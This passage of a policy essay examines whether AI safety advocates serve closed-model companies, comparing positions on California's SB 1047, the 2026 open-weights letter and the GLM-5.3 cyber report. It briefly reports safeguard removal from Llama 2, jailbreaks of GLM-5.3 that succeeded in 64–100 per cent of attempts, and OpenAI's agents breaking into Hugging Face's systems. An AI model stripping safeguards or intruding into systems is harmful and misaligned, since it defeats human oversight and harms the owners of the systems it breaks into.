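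Insiders and outsiders disagree most clearly about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked well in their small models, while OpenAI found that it did not work in gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the method matter, but they cannot make a precise comparison because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it.

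## Policy records: what independents and companies ask for

If independent advocates were serving the closed-model companies, even without meaning to, their policy requests should resemble the companies' requests and change when those change. Two disputes allow a comparison, one over a California bill in 2024 and one over Chinese open models in 2026.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill applied only to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost over $100 million. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to prevent it. Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would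 have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

The duties were the same for open and closed models but would have been harder for open developers to meet. The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but legislators limited this duty to copies under the developer's control because a developer can't shut down a copy someone else has downloaded. Developers also stayed responsible for modified versions of their models, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the modification. The MIT hackathon team had spent about $200 to make a version of Llama 2 with its safeguards removed. A company that published weights would therefore have had to guard against almost any modification a criminal could afford.

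No leading open model of the time was big enough for the bill to cover, so the argument was about future models. By Meta's account, the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or 38 per cent of the threshold.

On 7 August 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, the best-known independent advocates, wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and legislative leaders in support of SB 1047, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. OpenAI and Google, two of the largest sellers of closed models, opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Meta said the bill would discourage open release.

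Anthropic's position was closer to theirs. In July it had offered to support SB 1047 if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and barred the attorney general from suing before any harm occurred. Legislators accepted much of this in mid-August. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. The four professors had backed the stricter version a week before those amendments, so they were not waiting to see what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic had some influence on the bill, but used it to weaken the bill.

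Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Company lobbying may have influenced him, and so may academics who opposed the bill, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li. Either way, OpenAI, Google and Meta got the outcome they wanted and the independent advocates did not. This does not fit the usual version of the outcome claim, that frightened politicians pass rules that protect incumbents.

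### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

Events in 2026 at first fitted the capture charge better. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026), the news rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI. On 22 July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, normally fierce competitors, were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, although the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models.

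Within days of a free competitor appearing, the two leading American laboratories were telling officials that models of its kind were dangerous, which gave critics a very strong example.

Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, none of them universities, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists the signatories. Nvidia and Dell sell the hardware that models run on. Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs had published open models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that use them. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla have long promoted open-source software.

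The signatories wanted the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They granted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control copies. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

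An incident that month supported them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial closed models, but the models' safeguards against misuse blocked the requests. It had to use open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed the open-weights letter over the weekend. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the version of the letter with the longer list of signatories.

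Two companies on that list have ties to independent advocates. Hinton has invested in Cohere, and ServiceNow bought the company Bengio co-founded. Both companies asked Washington to leave open weights alone, while Hinton and Bengio urge restraint. Any stake either man still has in those companies would give him a financial reason to oppose restraint.

### Why a seller of closed models might sign

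Axios suggested that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This works well for Nvidia, which sells more chips when there are more models to run, but less well for OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed.

Google and Amazon may have signed partly because both publish some open models, so a broad restriction would have affected them too. They also rent out computing power, and many customers who want to run an open model have to rent it. A company with a large cloud business can lose a subscriber to a free model and still earn money from running that model.

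Signing also committed a company to very little. The signatories opposed "premature" restrictions without defining the word, and the letter does not mention compulsory testing, so a company could sign it and still lobby for a testing law. Companies also had a political reason to sign. It would have been a bad week to ask for limits on competitors, because the White House adviser David Sacks had championed open weights and Sam Altman was due to meet lawmakers and White House officials about OpenAI's coming models.

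OpenAI kept warning about open models after it signed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence that it wants open models to do well, and a cynic could read it as cover for opposing them.

Even so, the episode makes it hard to treat the incumbents as having a single interest. Google and Amazon can profit from open models that would hurt Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about regulation. On 21 July OpenAI endorsed a Massachusetts bill on frontier model safety that was weaker than the version Anthropic had backed a few weeks earlier. The version Anthropic backed required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and let the state's attorney general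 sue companies that did not comply. Anyone who claims that safety advocates serve the incumbents therefore has to specify which one, most likely Anthropic.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter. Critics accused it of protecting its closed-model business from competition. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, rejected that charge, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement on 27 July, he wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

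Officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open models. Amodei argued that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, because it would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to include terrorists or hostile governments. A company that only wanted to get rid of cheap competitors would have supported the ban or kept quiet about it, so his opposition is some evidence of other motives. That evidence is weaker because he was writing after several days of public accusations, when endorsing the ban would have seemed to prove his critics right.

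He also asked for strict limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The first two measures would help Anthropic commercially. China makes few advanced chips, so limiting its imports would slow the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open models. Ending large-scale distillation of Claude would slow them too. Amodei says his reason is that authoritarian governments must not overtake the United States in AI, and that it makes no difference whether their models are open. He may well believe this, but the two measures could have much the same effect as a ban on open models.

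The signatories of the July letter defended distillation as a normal technique and wanted narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. Critics also told Axios (*Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026) that Anthropic was an awkward messenger on the subject because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

Anthropic and the independent advocates both ask for compulsory testing. The tests would cover Anthropic's own models but exempt start-ups and universities with weaker ones. Amodei wrote that whether open models are more dangerous should be determined by tests "rather than be decided in advance". But the same test could affect open and closed models differently. Suppose an open model and a closed one could both help a terrorist. The closed one might pass because its owner filters requests and bans suspicious users, while the open one might fail because, as Stephen Casper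 and his co-authors warned, further training can undo its safeguards. Above some level of capability, a test that accounts for tampering could amount to a ban on open release.

That would be fair if the open model really is riskier, since a riskier model should fail more often. Amodei suspects that biology favours attackers, because someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccination campaign takes years. The signatories are more confident that broad access helps defenders. They disagree about marginal risk, and good tests could narrow that disagreement.

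Warning about AI has also cost Anthropic money. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using its newest models, Fable and Mythos, after a dispute about a security vulnerability, and both went offline for nearly three weeks. Critics accused Anthropic of helping to cause the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* analysis which found that about five in every 1,000 words Anthropic had published that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. The lost business is some evidence that Anthropic means its warnings, though warnings meant as a sales tactic could also have backfired.

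On 28 July Amodei and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. If governments used such tools, the leading laboratories would be restrained most directly, although slowing research can also protect their lead.

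### The report on GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI said that, to their knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release. Concordia had written a safety framework with Z.ai, so its praise is not fully independent, but the delay shows that a company with no closed frontier model to protect can see a reason for caution.

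On 29 September Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of known flaws in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview did so in 56.

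Anthropic's researchers then tried three simple ways of getting round the model's safeguards, which worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. None worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Blanco points out that these simulations did not run any code. They therefore measured how willing GLM-5.3 was to help, not whether an attack would have succeeded.

The report drew understandable suspicion. Seven weeks before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said that a free competitor was nearly as capable as its own product but much less safe. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that described the dispute as one with substantial commercial interests at stake, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on the other side. A week after the report, Lambert wrote of a "new wave of open-weight fear mongering". He later cited Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos as an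 example of exaggerated language. According to Blanco, he also argued that the public evidence links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Lambert has an interest too, since his newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter.

Readers don't have to rely on Anthropic for evidence of GLM-5.3's abilities. Twelve days earlier, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called it the open-weight model most capable in cybersecurity so far, about four months behind the American frontier. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledged that defenders can benefit from the model. How much harm will follow is still disputed, and Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to wait for evidence from others on that question.

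### What the independents asked for

Lessig and Russell joined Hinton and Bengio in supporting SB 1047, but independent advocates have also made requests that no closed-model company would have wanted them to make.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies closest to building it, so the ban would hurt them far more than it would hurt a start-up adapting an open model for hospitals.

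Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that this gave defenders a head start, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Bengio objected to Anthropic alone deciding who got the model, even though the decision looks like a success by ordinary safety reasoning. A spokesman for closed-model companies would have cited Glasswing as proof that they can be trusted with dangerous technology. Bengio's objection followed the principle he had applied to open weights two years earlier, that such decisions belong to the public.

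The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted something much narrower. In August 2024 several of its researchers and their co-authors, led by Doni Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu, proposed in *Science* that governments require safety tests before the release of the most advanced AI models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins or genomes. The rules would start with models trained with very large amounts of computing power, or with less computing power but especially sensitive data, and would not cover most biological models. They also wanted sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

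Universities and nonprofits build many of these biological models, including Evo, from the Arc Institute in California. Evo's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Tests for such models would do almost nothing to protect ChatGPT or Claude from free competitors. Screening DNA orders has no effect on competition between AI companies, since the cost falls on the firms that make DNA. Coefficient Giving has funded the centre, but it is hard to see what any investor in a closed-model company would gain from these proposals.

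Alex Petropoulos, Bengüsu Özcan and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wanted a broader system. In Transformer, they complained that developers alone decide whether to publish a model, with no shared standard. They cited OpenAI, which decided to release gpt-oss based on its own tests, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations.

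Under their proposal, more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. In the most sensitive fields, some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as hospitals and universities restrict access to medical databases. Their criticism applied to OpenAI as much as to the Chinese companies, and they wanted standards from outside the industry. *Media Monitor* reports that many experts now support some form of staged release, and that Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a concentration of power.

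The table compares these requests. A dash means no known position.

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | Publishing the most capable models | Compulsory tests or standards | Requests that would restrain closed-model companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | For | Against | For | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe |
| Bengio | For | Only with strong evidence of safety | For | The same ban; public control over who gets dangerous models |
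| Johns Hopkins researchers | – | No general limit | For advanced biological models | – |
| Centre for Future Generations researchers | – | Stricter conditions as models improve | For | Outside standards instead of company judgement |
| Anthropic | Mildly for, once amended | Against a ban; would not sign the July letter | For, open and closed | Testing of its own models |
| OpenAI | Against | Signed the July letter; still warns of the risks | Wants a national framework, with few details | Weaker version of the Massachusetts bill |
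| Google | Objected | Signed the July letter | – | – |
| Meta | Against | Among the first to sign | – | – |

The independent advocates agree with Anthropic more than with any other company, mainly about testing. The two groups share donors and friends, so they may influence each other, or they may propose the same remedy because they believe in the same danger. Cases where safety and profit lead to different requests are better evidence. Bruce Yandle suggested a similar way to tell his Baptists from his bootleggers. The independent advocates' main requests don't include a crackdown on distillation, which would protect Anthropic's investment. Hinton and Bengio also signed a call to ban superintelligence, and such a ban would destroy much of Anthropic's business plan.

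Hinton still wants to stop companies from publishing large models. Of all the requests, this one would help closed-model companies most, and it goes further than anything Anthropic says it wants. If he were following Anthropic's lead, he would have softened his position by now.

### How a well-meant rule can favour large firms

The independent advocates' proposals could still harm small companies. A rule can favour large firms even if no large firm asked for it, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A developer needs lawyers, auditors and a testing team however many customers it has.

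If testing and paperwork cost $5 million for each model, a company that spends $2 billion on a model would pay an extra 0.25 per cent, while one that spends $50 million would pay an extra 10 per cent. A university group with $5 million would have to double its budget. The rule might therefore give the large company an advantage over smaller developers, even if the company complains about it.

Brooks argues that the legal environment is inherently unfavourable to open developers because they have no control over their models once people download them. A closed-model company can show a court that it corrected a dangerous flaw the same afternoon, but an open developer cannot, so a rule that makes both liable for misuse will frighten the open developer more. Brooks would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures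 cannot reduce. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access may favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

A testing agency could also delay releases. Sacks mocked the idea as "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and that China would not adopt the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). A three-month wait could bankrupt a start-up with one model and six months of cash, but would only be a nuisance for OpenAI, which has other products to sell.

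The point about China supports the capture charge less than it seems to. An American testing law would burden American open developers such as Reflection AI, but the free Chinese models that compete hardest with Claude and ChatGPT, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, would stay available. Closed-model companies would gain much from the law only if the government also banned the Chinese models, which Amodei says he does not want, or if China agreed to similar tests, as he hopes it might.

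### Proposals that limit the advantage

Some features of a rule make it less likely to favour large firms, and several of the proposals already include them.

The simplest way to limit the burden of compliance is a high threshold. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so if compliance had cost $5 million, it would have added at most 5 per cent to the cost of training. California's later law, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025, reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Johns Hopkins proposals also exclude most developers.

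But a threshold based on money can miss dangerous models. A small company might build one cheaply, as Newsom said in his veto, and training costs for a given level of ability keep falling. A threshold based on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test the model to see whether it meets the threshold, which brings back some of the fixed cost.

Governments can avoid this by paying for the tests. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 at public expense, and the American one did the same with GLM-5.3. If they did this for every model near the threshold, small developers would not need their own testing departments. The law could also let a developer publish if the institute had not raised a specific concern within, say, 30 days, which would answer part of Sacks's objection. Z.ai's own delay was only two weeks, though that may be too short to find out how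 a model behaves after determined tampering.

Regulators could also judge models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk each adds beyond what is already available. A small developer could then match an existing open model without proving its own harmless from scratch, though regulators would have to track the cumulative risk across releases.

Staged release helps open developers if it has an end. The Centre for Future Generations' idea of giving some weights only to verified users could favour large companies, which already have staff to check identities. A public body could do the checking for everyone. A rule could also specify in advance what evidence would move a model to the next stage, so that a temporary restriction did not become permanent by default.

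SB 1047 would also have begun work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The signatories of the July letter asked for much the same thing two years later. More public computing power would lower the cost of competing with the largest firms, several of which have publicly endorsed it, but it would not make a dangerous model safe to publish.
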